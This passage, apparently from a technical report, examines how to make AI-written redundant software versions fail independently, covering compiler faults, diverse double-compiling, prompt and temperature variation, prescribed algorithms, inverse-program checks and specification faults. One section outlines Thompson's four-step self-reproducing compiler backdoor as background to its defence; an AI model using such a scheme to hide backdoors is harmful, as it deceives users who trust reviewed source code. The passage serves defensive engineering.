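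The compiler then removed much of the remaining diversity. For one libgcrypt function, seven different C variants compiled to the same machine code once the optimiser was on. This limits the protection, because if LLVM makes two variants identical before a faulty step, that step will miscompile both. Go variants were more often identical to one another than C variants were, but the kinds of processor instruction they used overlapped less with the reference's (69% on average, against 81% for C).

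To test the protection, the researchers gave the tool three functions, each of which triggered an unresolved miscompilation in Clang 15, 17 or 18. The tool produced ten proven variants for two of the functions and two for the third. Clang miscompiled only the original function each time, so its result differed from the variants' results and the program stopped instead of continuing with a wrong value. However, adding one variant roughly doubles the time the function takes.

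This was an easy test because each function contained little besides the code that triggers the fault, so almost any rewrite was likely to avoid the fault. In a longer function, a variant might keep the few lines that trigger it. Every variant also passes through LLVM, so a fault that does not depend on how the source is written would affect them all.

The proof can preserve a compiler error as well as the reference function's own faults. If Clang's front end mistranslates the reference, alive-tv compares the variants with the mistranslation and rejects the correct ones.

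### Do different compilers make the same mistakes?

A simpler defence is to compile the same source code with two compilers, which needs no AI model. It works if the compilers rarely fail on the same programs, and the best evidence on this comes from compiler testing.

Yang, Regehr and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. Csmith avoids everything that the C standard leaves undefined, so each program has only one correct output and any disagreement means that at least one compiler is wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently miscompiled some valid programs. But they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

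This is very different from Knight and Leveson's result, and Yang and colleagues suggest a reason. Most compiler bugs are in steps that work on the intermediate representation, and different compilers use very different representations. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, what makes a program difficult to compile depends mostly on the compiler's internal design, which separate teams do not share.

The finding covers only identical wrong outputs, though, not all coincident failures. A Csmith program outputs a checksum calculated from many of its variables, so if two compilers made different mistakes on the same program, their checksums would almost certainly differ. Yang and colleagues never saw a vote without a clear winner, which suggests that such double failures were rare. But such failures would still matter in a system with only two possible outputs, where two wrong answers always match.

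In 2011 Csmith also left out parts of C, including strings and floating-point numbers, which most control software uses. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that when Csmith had almost stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, other methods still found many. Comparing compilers would also miss any mistake that they all made.

Shared errors seem most likely where the language standard is unclear. In *restrict pointer* (2022), muecker reported that GCC and Clang both assume that two variables occupy different memory, although the C standard seems to say otherwise. The report suggests that the standard should probably change. This problem resembles the one with the sentence about angles in Knight and Leveson's specification.

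More recent work shows that compiler faults remain common and can stay hidden for years. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025) found a GCC miscompilation that had existed since at least 2006. The 124 LLVM faults in Tan and colleagues' study were all fixed between July 2024 and September 2026. These studies don't overturn the earlier finding, because they count faults in each compiler and don't measure how often two compilers fail together.

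A maker with only one compiler can build the program twice with different optimisation settings. In *An Empirical Comparison of Compiler Testing Techniques*, Chen, Hu and colleagues found that comparing builds from different settings is better at revealing optimiser faults, while comparing builds from different compilers is better at revealing other faults. Turning the optimiser off does not avoid every fault, since Yang and colleagues found two miscompilation bugs in GCC and nine in LLVM that appeared even without optimisation.

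Another option is to use a compiler with fewer faults. CompCert is a C compiler whose main translation steps have been mathematically proved correct. Yang and colleagues found errors in its unproved parts, but after its developers extended the proof, about six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no further miscompilations.

AI models can now write compilers too, but the first prominent example would be a poor choice to pair with GCC. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) describes how an Anthropic team spent over $20,000 using Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler that can build the Linux kernel. Regehr (2026) cites tests in which it miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs, while the GCC versions that Yang and colleagues tested miscompiled fewer than one in 2,000. The two sets of programs may not have been equally hard, but with a gap this large, nearly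 every disagreement between the compilers would be the new compiler's mistake. Newer models may write more reliable compilers.

### A backdoor that is not in the source code

Compiler faults can also be deliberate. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how to hide a backdoor in a C compiler that is itself written in C:

1. Change the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account.
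2. Add a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes.
3. Compile this source code and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Delete both changes from the source code.

A compiler whose source code is clean can still contain a backdoor, because the installed compiler used to build it can put the backdoor back each time. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Ken Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed. In redundant software, such a compiler could add the same hidden weakness to every version it builds.

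### Checking a compiler with a second one

*Diverse double-compiling* can expose this kind of backdoor. Henry Spencer proposed the idea in 1998, and *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) proved that it works under stated assumptions. The method involves a suspect compiler A, its published source code S, and a second, trusted compiler T. In the simplest case, A's makers say they built A by compiling S with a compiler that was also built from S.

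1. Compile S with T. Call the result X.
2. Compile S with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X will not look like A, because T generates machine code in its own way. But if A has not been tampered with, X and A are both correct translations of S, so they should behave identically. Compiling S with either one should give the same file, so Y should equal A. If A has a backdoor that is not in S, T should not add it, so X and Y will not contain it and the comparison will fail.

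Wheeler used the method successfully on GCC and on a small Lisp compiler with a planted backdoor. It depends on several assumptions:

- T, the computers and the comparison program contain nothing malicious that affects this test.
- T handles the programming language in the way S needs, including any non-standard features.
- The compiler that S describes always gives the same output for the same input.

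An ordinary bug or an unrecorded build setting can cause a mismatch, just as an attack can. Wheeler therefore recommends first checking that A can reproduce itself from S. A compiler with a backdoor can pass this check, so the comparison with T is still necessary.

T can be slow and limited, since it only has to compile S correctly. Double-compiling is also less vulnerable to coincident failures than N-version programming, because it uses only one input, the compiler's source code, while redundant versions must not fail together on any input they might receive. Wheeler accepts that A and T could make the same mistake when compiling that code, but thinks it extremely unlikely that both would contain the same self-copying backdoor by accident.

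A match shows that A corresponds to the source code S, but not that S is correct or harmless. If S contains a backdoor, T will compile it too, and the files will still match. People still have to review S, but they no longer have to inspect the compiler's machine code, which is much harder to read.

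## Prompt wording and sampling temperature

Changing the prompt or the sampling temperature affects the code as the model writes it, whereas a second compiler can only protect against faults that arise after the source code exists. These changes are also the easiest to make, because the maker only edits a sentence or a number and runs the same model again. Both easily change a program's text, but there is little evidence that they make versions fail on different inputs.

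### What the two settings change

A language model writes a program one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token that could come next, and the sampling software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. At temperature T, the token with score z_i has the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

The boiler program must order a shutdown when the pressure reaches 100 bar. The model has written `if pressure` and now needs a comparison sign. Only `>=` is right at exactly 100 bar. Suppose the model scores `>` at 2, `>=` at 1 and `<` at 0.

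| Temperature | `>` | `>=` | `<` | Chance that two versions are both wrong at 100 bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 78% |
| 1.0 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 56% | 29% | 15% | 51% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the model always writes `>`, so a second version is a copy of the first. A higher temperature makes the correct sign, `>=`, more likely. But if the scores of `>` and `>=` were swapped, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 would increase the chance that both versions are wrong from 2% to 19%.

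A program also needs hundreds of tokens, and one bad choice can ruin it. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a fatal error, 95% of 500-token programs contain no fatal error. At 1 in 1,000, the share falls to 61%.

The model calculates its scores for the next token from all the preceding text, so a new prompt can change their order, which temperature never does. Adding "including 100 bar itself" might give `>=` the highest score, while asking more politely probably wouldn't. A new prompt therefore helps only if it changes the scores at the points where the model makes mistakes.

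### Raising the temperature

Almeida and colleagues generated programs at five temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. At 1.5, a pair of AI programs failed 3.51 times less often than a single program on the 3n+1 problem and 4.73 times less often on Factovisors. Both ratios rose with temperature, but on Factors and Factorials the ratio stayed at about 1.15. Two of the five commercial models had no temperature setting, so this method isn't always available.

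Raising the temperature, however, reduced the number of Factovisors programs that passed at least one test, from 3,723 (about 78% of those requested) at the lowest temperature to 1,964 (41%) at the highest.

These ratios compare a pair with a single program made at the same temperature, so they don't show that a pair made at 1.5 fails less often than a pair made at 0.5. They can also rise without any new diversity. If all the faulty programs in a pool fail the same tests, the ratio is one divided by the share of programs that are faulty. For the full AI pools, which combine all temperatures, that would give 2.8 on 3n+1, 1.2 on Factors and Factorials, and 1.6 on Factovisors. The first two are close to the published figures, and only the Factovisors ratio is clearly different. Even on Factovisors, weaker models may have dropped out at high temperatures and left a better pool.

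When the partner was a human-written program, temperature did not affect the ratio, which stayed at about 2.34, 8.20 and 15.20 on the three problems. Almeida and colleagues conclude that temperature changes the AI programs' errors but not how much they differ from human ones.

The constant ratio for 3n+1 has a simpler explanation. Human programs fail about 43% of the time on the 3,725 tests in which the first number is larger than the second. If nearly all the AI failures are on those tests, a human partner will also fail in about 43% of those cases, which gives a ratio of 1/0.43, or 2.33. The constant ratio therefore suggests that the AI programs failed on the same tests at every temperature, although temperature may have changed how many programs contained the fault.

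### Mixing temperatures

A maker could also write one version at a low temperature and another at a high one. The evidence on this uses *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem completely. Like a 1-out-of-2 system, pass@k requires only one success, but it counts whole problems. Two programs that each fail a different test therefore count as a failure, even though a 1-out-of-2 system built from them would pass every test.

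Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, tested four small open models on contest programming, mathematics and reasoning about what people believe. They typically made 1,500 attempts per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly all questions followed one of the two patterns in the boiler example. Either the model solved the question at temperature zero and got worse as the temperature rose, or it failed at zero, improved up to some point and then declined.

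The best temperature varies by question, so mixing temperatures should help. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports an average gain of 7.3 points over using one temperature. Orly and colleagues found that the best possible mix beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts, but most of that advantage disappeared when they chose the single temperature to suit the number of attempts.

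An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. At the low temperature, an attempt fails on problem X with probability 0.1 and always fails on problem Y. At the high temperature, it fails on X with probability 0.5 and on Y with probability 0.7.

| Pair | Both fail on X | Both fail on Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two low | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.505 |
| One low, one high | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.375 |
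| Two high | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.370 |

The mixed pair is much better than two low-temperature attempts, but no better than two high-temperature ones.

Pursuing variety for its own sake also seems to help little. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) tested a sampler designed to produce more varied solutions to school mathematics problems. The solutions became more varied, but ten attempts solved no more problems than ten attempts with ordinary sampling. When the sampler selected for variety alone, single-attempt accuracy fell from 68% to 50%.

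### Three ways of asking for the same program

Nogueira and colleagues tested whether using different prompts reduces shared failures. At a fixed temperature of 0.6, 40.0% of the programs were fully correct after a plain request, 42.8% after a request to reason step by step, and 37.8% after a request for an unconventional solution.

Changing the prompt lowered the overlap score Z by only 0.03, compared with 0.36 for changing the model. These correspond to drops of about 0.01 and 0.12 in the correlation φ. With three programs, majority voting achieved 0.41 of the gain possible under independence when all the programs came from the same prompt style, and 0.44 when the styles were mixed. With five programs, the figures were 0.42 and 0.44.

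The difference for three programs is barely statistically significant (p = 0.043). It amounts to less than half a percentage point of reliability, so it matters even less in practice than the gain from mixing languages.

Most of the programs compared also came from different models, whether or not they shared a prompt style. The result therefore mainly shows what a second prompt adds when the models already differ. Nogueira and colleagues didn't publish how much it adds when only one model is available. Their "unconventional" prompt also let the model choose the method, which is a weaker intervention than prescribing an algorithm.

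### Rewording the task

Rewording a prompt can change how a model interprets an unclear requirement. *SPARK* (Taherkhani, Hemmati and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that had to write statistics to a table. With the original prompt, the model repeatedly headed a column `field`, while the tests expected `key`. When the same request was phrased as a question, the model wrote `key`.

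The researchers had GPT-4o reword programming tasks in fourteen ways, such as changing the verbs, the tense or the name of the function. Three models then wrote programs and tests from each wording, and the system selected a program from the largest agreeing group. For comparison, an existing method called CodeT selected programs in a similar way from eight runs of the original prompt. Averaged over three models and three benchmarks, the results were as follows:

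| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, no selection | 40.8% |
| CodeT, original prompt repeated | 42.9% |
| All fourteen rewordings | 43.0% |
| Rewordings chosen on another benchmark | 44.0% |

Repeating the original prompt achieves nearly all the gain from using every rewording. In four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, using all the rewordings did worse than the best simpler method. Choosing the rewordings in advance added about one point. Taherkhani and colleagues report gains of up to 4.1 points over CodeT, but in the case with the largest gain, CodeT did worse than a single run of the plain prompt, and the gain over that single run was 0.6 points.

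Rewording a prompt can also change a requirement, which puts a new fault into the redundant version written from it. When the researchers checked 500 rewordings by hand, 96% had kept the original meaning, but only 80% of those that turned an instruction into a question had. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) cites an earlier study in which even natural variations in wording lowered performance by up to 21.2%.

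Some studies measured only the variety of the output. *Code Roulette* (2025) found that typos, synonyms and paraphrases change the syntax trees of the resulting programs, but did not test whether the programs worked. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) found that using several languages made answers to cultural questions more varied, but this is not evidence about failures in code.

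### Roles and advice

Another common idea is to give the model a role. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write 100 programs for each of 399 short Python tasks and counted how many tasks it solved at least once.

| Addition to the prompt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 82.1% |
| A nonsense poem | 81.6% |
| Roles, such as "mentor" or "innovator" | 82.6% |
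| Advice on how to approach the problem | 89.9% |

Roles made almost no difference, while varied advice helped considerably. Wang and colleagues also found gains from rewording on another set of Python tasks. However, they report the best of three variants for each model, and some variants used other models to do the rewording.

Stronger models benefited less from proposing their own ideas and working from them. The share of tasks solved within 100 attempts rose from 90.9% to 95.7% for the smallest of three Qwen2.5 models but stayed at 96.3% for the largest. Today's models are much stronger than any of these and may benefit even less, though such easy tasks also leave a strong model little room to improve.

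On mathematics problems, the benefit of varying the prompt didn't carry over consistently to majority voting, which selects the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Among many attempts, at least one will almost certainly be right, but the wrong answer will win the vote. A new prompt helps the vote only if it makes the right answer more common than any wrong one.

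### Prompts in other human languages

In *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave three models graduate-level science questions and compared four runs of the same English prompt with four English paraphrases and with four different languages. Most studies of prompts lack this comparison. The table shows averages over the three models, with the paraphrases and languages chosen at random.

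| Source of the four answers | At least one right | Majority vote right |
|---|---|---|
| Same English prompt | 68.9% | 55.4% |
| English paraphrases | 68.8% | 54.8% |
| Four languages | 71.9% | 53.5% |

Paraphrasing was no better than repetition on either measure. Using several languages increased the chance that at least one answer was right but made the vote slightly less accurate. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) also found, on two other question sets, that answers in several languages were more likely to include a right one.

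However, all these questions were multiple-choice. With four options, four random guesses include the right answer 68% of the time, so scattering the answers can alone improve the first column. A program is very unlikely to be right by luck.

*Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (Afrin, Midolo and colleagues, 2026) translated 460 Python and Java coding tasks into Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian. Chinese prompts improved all three models' Python results. GPT-4o mini's pass rate, for example, rose from 23% to 30%. But Hindi prompts cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Java pass rate from 37% to 18%. On a second benchmark, which required whole Python classes, Chinese had no consistent advantage.

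Afrin and colleagues didn't report how often the English and Chinese prompts failed together, but their effect sizes allow an estimate. When only one of the two prompts led GPT-4o mini to a correct Python program, it was the Chinese one 78% of the time. Together with the pass rates, this implies that both prompts failed in about 67% of cases, compared with 54% if the failures were independent. At least one of the two programs would therefore be correct in about 33% of cases, only three percentage points more than with the Chinese prompt alone.

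Translation can also introduce mistakes. In its drafts, GPT-4 sometimes translated technical terms that should have stayed in English, such as a dictionary "key", and native speakers had to correct them.

### Several answers from one prompt

A maker can also ask for several different solutions in a single reply. The model then writes each solution with the earlier ones in its context. This helps it avoid repeating a method, but a misreading in the first solution can carry over to the rest.

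*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared prompts asking for one solution with prompts asking for several on 80 mathematics problems. A problem counted as solved if any of the solutions was right, which should favour asking for several. Even so, the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models showed no statistically clear difference. Claude solved eight problems only when asked for one solution, and one problem only when asked for several.

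Jangra and Muresan got more varied programs by showing a model its earlier solutions, but they did not measure failures. Without evidence that this also makes the programs fail on different inputs, it is safer to write redundant versions in separate sessions.

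## Requiring different algorithms

Nogueira and colleagues asked for an "unconventional" solution but left the choice of method to the model. A maker can instead prescribe the method, for example by requiring one version to use a formula, another to search through the possibilities, and a third to use *dynamic programming*, which builds the answer from a table of answers to smaller problems.

Requiring different algorithms breaks the rule of classic N-version programming that the specification shouldn't hint at a method. But that rule is about hints that every team receives, whereas giving each version a different instruction makes the versions more varied. AI models may need such instructions more than people do, since Lee and colleagues found that the models' correct solutions were less varied than people's.

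### How the method changes which inputs are hard

Suppose a program must count the shortest routes between opposite corners of a street grid that is a blocks wide and b blocks high. It can do this in three ways:

- The formula is (a + b)! / (a! × b!).
- A search follows every route and counts them one at a time.
- Dynamic programming fills in a table with the number of routes to each crossing, adding up the numbers for the crossings just before it.

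The formula overflows 64-bit integers when it needs 21!. The search becomes too slow when there are many routes. Dynamic programming avoids both problems, but suppose this version sets up the edge of the table incorrectly, so it fails when the grid has no height.

| Grid | Correct answer | Formula | Search | Dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 0 | 1 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 10 by 11 | 352,716 | Wrong | Right | Right |
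| 20 by 20 | 137,846,528,820 | Wrong | Too slow | Right |

The formula and dynamic programming work well as a pair because they fail on different grids. Pairing the formula with the search is pointless because the search is too slow only on large grids, where the formula is also wrong. Both pairs use two different algorithms, but in Littlewood and Miller's terms the first pair has a negative covariance and the second a positive one.

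Prescribing the method doesn't prevent a shared misreading. If the specification mentions "a 2 by 2 grid" without specifying whether the dimensions count blocks or crossings, the answer could be 6 or 2, and all three versions might return the wrong one.

Requiring a different algorithm could, however, have helped with the wrong circle in Ron and colleagues' experiment. A version could draw a disc of the permitted radius around each of the three points and check whether the discs have a point in common. If they do, that point is the centre of a suitable circle. A version required to use this method would not need to calculate the circle through the three points, though rounding may cause other errors when the discs barely touch.

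A prescribed method may also be slower, or the model may be less proficient with it and make more mistakes, which are particularly harmful in a majority vote. The maker also has to check that the generator used the method.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have measured coincident failures among AI-written versions that differ only in a prescribed algorithm. Nogueira et al. and Ron et al. varied other factors. A direct test would use one model and one language, prescribe algorithm A for half the programs and algorithm B for the rest, and compare how often AB pairs fail on the same inputs with how often AA and BB pairs do.

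*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) observes that models often produce many similar wrong programs. Its method, PlanSearch, tries to get a model to consider different approaches. The model writes down varied observations about a problem and uses them to make plans in ordinary language before it writes any code. PlanSearch produced a wider range of solutions than the methods it was compared with, and the diversity of the ideas accurately predicted how much the search improved results.

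Those gains come from finding a correct program among many attempts, so they don't measure how often two chosen versions fail together. But a maker could use the same approach to get a list of plans, pick two with different weak points, and give each to a separate session. Two short plans are also easier to compare than two finished programs.

### Evolved programs

Researchers were generating cheap software versions automatically long before language models could write code. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) used a technique that imitates evolution. The technique starts with a population of programs, scores them on test cases, and forms each new generation by combining and randomly altering programs, favouring those with better scores.

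The programs controlled a system that stops aircraft on a runway with a cable. Each program chose the brake pressure after every 10 metres of cable. It had to stop the aircraft in time without putting too much force on the cable, the aircraft or the pilot.

Feldt varied eight settings, each with two possible values. Four determined what a program could contain, such as "if" statements, sine and exponential functions, or subroutines. Restricting a program's contents is close to prescribing an algorithm, because it limits the methods that can evolve. The other four settings changed the scoring, the choice of test cases and the mutation rate. Feldt ran 16 combinations of settings five times each and tested the best program from each run on 10,000 combinations of aircraft mass and speed.

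The 80 programs failed 13% of these tests on average. In 64% of 2,400 random comparisons, two programs made with different settings had less correlated failures than two made with the same settings. Feldt's significance test gives a probability below 10⁻¹⁰ that this was chance, but that figure is too low because the comparisons reused the same 80 programs. Some of the difference may also come from unequal failure rates, which lower the correlation even when programs have the same weaknesses. Without the five least reliable combinations of settings, the 64% fell to 56%.

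The diversity was also mostly among the bad programs. Over all pairs, the correlation φ went as low as −0.21, but among the ten best programs the lowest value was 0.55. Feldt formed all 120 possible triples from those ten, and in 41 of them a majority vote failed less often than the triple's best member. The largest improvement was from 559 failures for the best member to 444 for the vote, which is still more than the 392 failures of the best single program. If failures had been independent, a triple of typical top-ten programs would have failed about 89 tests.

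Some aircraft were hard for nearly every program. On 22 of the tests, 79 of the 80 programs failed. Many programs braked light, fast aircraft too sharply, probably because they didn't account for mass properly. Feldt suggested giving programs a memory to store and compare earlier measurements, which none of the eight settings did. Varying the method helps only if at least one method can handle the hard inputs.

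Feldt did not separate the effects of the eight settings, so the experiment doesn't show whether limiting the programs' building blocks mattered more than changing how the programs were scored.

### Neural networks

In the same decade, other researchers compared ways of making small neural networks fail differently. A network starts with random *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and training adjusts them to fit a set of examples. A developer can vary the initial weights, the architecture or the training data.

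*Network Generalization Differences Quantified* (Partridge, 1996) found that changing the initial weights and changing the number of internal units had similar effects on how networks differed on new inputs. *Combining diverse neural nets* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 1997) argued that changing the training data matters much more than either. Sharkey and Sharkey trained networks to recognise two faults in a simulated ship's engine from the cylinder pressure, the temperature, or both.

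| Difference between the two networks | Correlation between failures |
|---|---|
| Initial weights only, both trained on pressure | 0.94 or higher |
| One trained on pressure, the other on temperature | 0.40 at most, usually near zero |
| One trained on temperature, the other on both | 0.77 at most, usually near zero |

Each network failed only about six of 314 tests, so the individual correlations are imprecise, but the contrast is too large for that to matter much.

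Partridge and Yates (1997), in *Data-Defined Problems and Multiversion Neural-Net Systems*, described trained networks as highly sensitive to their initial weights. Sharkey and Sharkey disagreed, arguing in effect that initial weights affect whether a network learns its examples, but that networks which do learn them usually make the same mistakes afterwards.

Rerunning a language model with the same prompt is a little like changing a neural network's initial weights. Training the network on temperature instead of pressure is a bigger change than using a new algorithm, because the network has to solve a different problem, even though it must give the same diagnosis.

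When versions are easy to produce, Partridge and Yates also suggested making more than necessary and then choosing the group that works best together. They had tested ways of choosing the group in *Engineering Multiversion Neural-Net Systems* (1996). In the 1997 study, they trained 132 networks to recognise distorted letters and used 16,000 examples to select groups of nine with diverse failures. On 4,000 new letters, the groups' failures were almost as diverse as on the examples used to select them.

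But combining diverse versions again failed to beat the best single version. In the most accurate group, the networks were right 79.8% of the time on average, a simple majority vote 85.9%, and the best network 88.6%. A group chosen because its networks gave different wrong answers did worse, at 81.6%. Nogueira and colleagues saw the same pattern with GPT-OSS.

### Checking a program against its inverse

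Changing the problem is another way to make a model use a different algorithm. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, use this to pick out correct programs:

1. A model transforms the original problem, for example by inverting it, so that a program receives the output and must find the input.
2. The model separately writes many programs for the original problem and for the transformed one.
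3. A tool looks for pairs, one program from each set, that satisfy an exact relation.
4. The tool selects a program from the pairs that match, or declines to answer if none do.

Spreadsheet columns make a good small example. Their names run from A to Z and continue with AA, AB and so on. This program should turn a column's number into its name:

```python
def to_letters(n):
    letters = ""
    while n > 0:
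        letters = chr(65 + (n - 1) % 26) + letters
        n = n // 26
    return letters
```

The second-last line of the loop is right, but the last one should divide n − 1 by 26, not n. The inverse problem is to turn a name into a number, and this program does it correctly:

```python
def to_number(letters):
    n = 0
    for c in letters:
        n = 26 * n + ord(c) - 64
    return n
```

Running one after the other should return the original number:

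| Column number | Correct name | Name from the faulty program | Number from the inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Y | Y | 25 |
| 26 | Z | AZ | 52 |
| 27 | AA | AA | 27 |
| 52 | AZ | BZ | 78 |

If most versions of the first program had this fault, a majority vote would accept AZ for column 26. An inverse program would expose the fault unless it read AZ as 26 and BZ as 52, and there is no obvious reason to write one that does.

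Dai and colleagues set three conditions for a useful transformation:

- The new problem must be different enough that the model is unlikely to make the corresponding mistake.
- Each possible behaviour of a program for the original problem, right or wrong, must match exactly one behaviour of a program for the new problem.
- A correct program must match a correct program.

For a simple inversion, the relation between a program p and an inverse q requires that q(p(x)) equal x for every input x and that q give different results for different names. The second requirement is needed because the first tests q only on names that p produces. The faulty program never produces Z, so without the second requirement, q could do anything with Z and still match. When Dai and colleagues removed such extra requirements from their relations, a matching program was 23% less likely to be correct.

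Paraphrasing the task gives an exact relation, since the two programs must behave identically, but it fails the first condition because the model recognises the problem and repeats its mistake. Translating the task into Chinese brought little improvement for the same reason. AI-written checks often fail the second condition. For example, a check that a column name contains only capital letters would accept both Z and AZ for column 26.

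### Why matching answers become better evidence

Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 30% of the time, makes one mistake 60% of the time and makes another 10% of the time. Two separate programs for the problem agree with probability

0.3² + 0.6² + 0.1² = 0.46

and are both correct with probability 0.09. So when they agree, they are right only 20% of the time.

Now suppose the inverse problem has the same three probabilities, but the common mistake in each problem corresponds to the rare mistake in the other. The programs then match with probability

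0.3² + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.21

and 43% of the matches are correct. Neither problem became easier. The improvement comes from pairing likely mistakes with unlikely ones, much as a negative covariance helps a mixed pair in Littlewood and Miller's model.

Dai and colleagues prove that a transformation with this kind of benefit exists, given certain assumptions about how models make mistakes. They don't prove that inverting a particular problem will work, so the evidence for inversion comes from their experiments.

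### What triangulation achieved

The researchers tested three models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 175 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, with 30 programs for each problem. A program that matched a partner was about 16 percentage points more likely to be correct than one that passed the best of the alternative checks, which included AI-written tests and conditions on the output. The tool checked each relation by running the programs on AI-written inputs, so a match did not prove that the relation always held.

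The gain was smaller when the tool had to select one program or decline to answer. The programs it selected were correct about 7 percentage points more often than those chosen by a rule that accepts an answer only if at least half the programs agree on it. The tool also used about five times as many tokens as choosing the most common behaviour.

Triangulation is most useful when correct programs are rare. In one problem, a program must replace the question marks in a text with letters so that the letters of a second text appear in it in order, possibly with gaps. For "a?a" and "ab", the answer is "aba". GPT-4o solved this problem only 7% of the time and made the same mistake 23% of the time, so voting would choose the mistake.

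This problem is difficult to invert because it can have several right answers, so the tool asked for two other kinds of program. One listed every valid way to fill in the question marks. The other took the original text and a completed version, and listed every second text for which that completion would be valid. The tool found a pair of these programs whose lists agreed, then used the first program's list to check the original programs. The tool rejected the common mistake and selected a correct program.

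The method can still fail when both programs share a mistake. This accounted for 17% of the tool's wrong decisions, often because the model had solved the inverse problem with a copy of the original solution. In the spreadsheet example, an inverse program could try 1, 2, 3 and so on until `to_letters` produced the name it was given. If it used the faulty `to_letters`, it would turn AZ back into 26 and hide the fault. A maker who prescribes different algorithms should look for the same shortcut, where one version calls or rebuilds the other.

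Inversion also doesn't fix an ambiguous specification, and Dai and colleagues assume there is no ambiguity. If the model wrongly numbers the columns from 0 in both programs, the programs match but are both wrong.

An inverse program can't replace a failed version, because it doesn't calculate the required output. It could check another version's output while the system runs, and stop the system if the check fails. This works better for some functions than others. A column's name corresponds to only one number, but an inverse of the boiler program, given the output "shut down", would have to describe every pressure that requires a shutdown. Dai and colleagues say that programs with yes-or-no outputs may be impractical to invert, and many safety functions have such outputs.

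### Recursion, loops and proof

A program's structure can also affect whether anyone can prove it correct. In *Diversifying to Verify*, Yu and Martins (2026) studied this with a tool called Diversify2Verify. They had OpenAI models write four programs for each of 73 programming tasks, two storing the data in arrays and two in lists. In each pair, one program used *recursion*, where a function calls itself on a smaller part of the problem, and the other was *imperative*, using loops and variables that change as the program runs.

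All 292 programs passed 20 tests. An AI model then added the intermediate statements that a proof needs, and automatic provers tried to show that each program met a formal specification. If a proof failed, the model had two chances to repair it.

| Versions | Proved at first | Proved after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 58 of 146 | 84 of 146 |
| Imperative | 38 of 146 | 70 of 146 |

Recursive programs probably did better because many of the specifications were recursive too. For example, the sum of a list is its first number plus the sum of the rest, and a recursive program can follow that definition directly. For a loop, the model also has to state that the running total always equals the sum of the numbers read so far, and it often failed to find the right statement. The choice between arrays and lists made little difference, with 79 and 75 programs proved.

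At least one of the four versions was proved for 49 of the 73 tasks. The best single type, recursive programs with arrays, succeeded on 44. But four versions also give four chances to find a proof, and Yu and Martins did not compare this with four attempts at the same type. Some of the five extra tasks may therefore come from repeated attempts rather than different structures.

The study measured how easy the programs were to prove correct, not how often they failed together. A failed proof doesn't mean a program is wrong, and 62 of the 138 unproved programs were missing only one part of the proof. But if one version in a 1-out-of-2 system were proved correct, the pair could fail only if the specification was wrong or something outside the program, such as the compiler or the prover, was faulty. The formal specification is the weak point, because an AI model wrote it and every version with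 the same data structure used it. After an AI review of the results, Yu and Martins found one specification weak enough to accept incorrect programs.

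## Changing the form of the specification

Using different models, languages or algorithms doesn't protect against a fault in the specification, because every version is built from it. If the specification states a wrong requirement, every version that follows it will fail on the same inputs. If it is incomplete or ambiguous, each generator has to fill in the missing detail, and the versions will differ on that point only if the generators fill it in differently.

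Suppose a sentence has two possible readings, and each version independently follows the wrong one with probability r. Both versions in a pair are then wrong with probability r², and they disagree with probability 2r(1 − r). A disagreement can alert the maker to the problem.

| Chance of the wrong reading | Both versions wrong | Two versions disagree | Three versions disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
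| 0.9 | 81% | 18% | 27% |

If most models misinterpret a specification in the same way, extra versions will rarely reveal the error. Knight and Leveson's specification contained a fault of this general kind, a false sentence about angles.

Testing is worse at removing specification faults than coding mistakes. Bishop reports that in the German reactor experiment with three languages, 12 of 104 faults came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed only 2 of these 12, compared with 84 of the other 92, so 10 of the 18 remaining faults came from the specification. One likely reason is that the test writers rely on the same specification.

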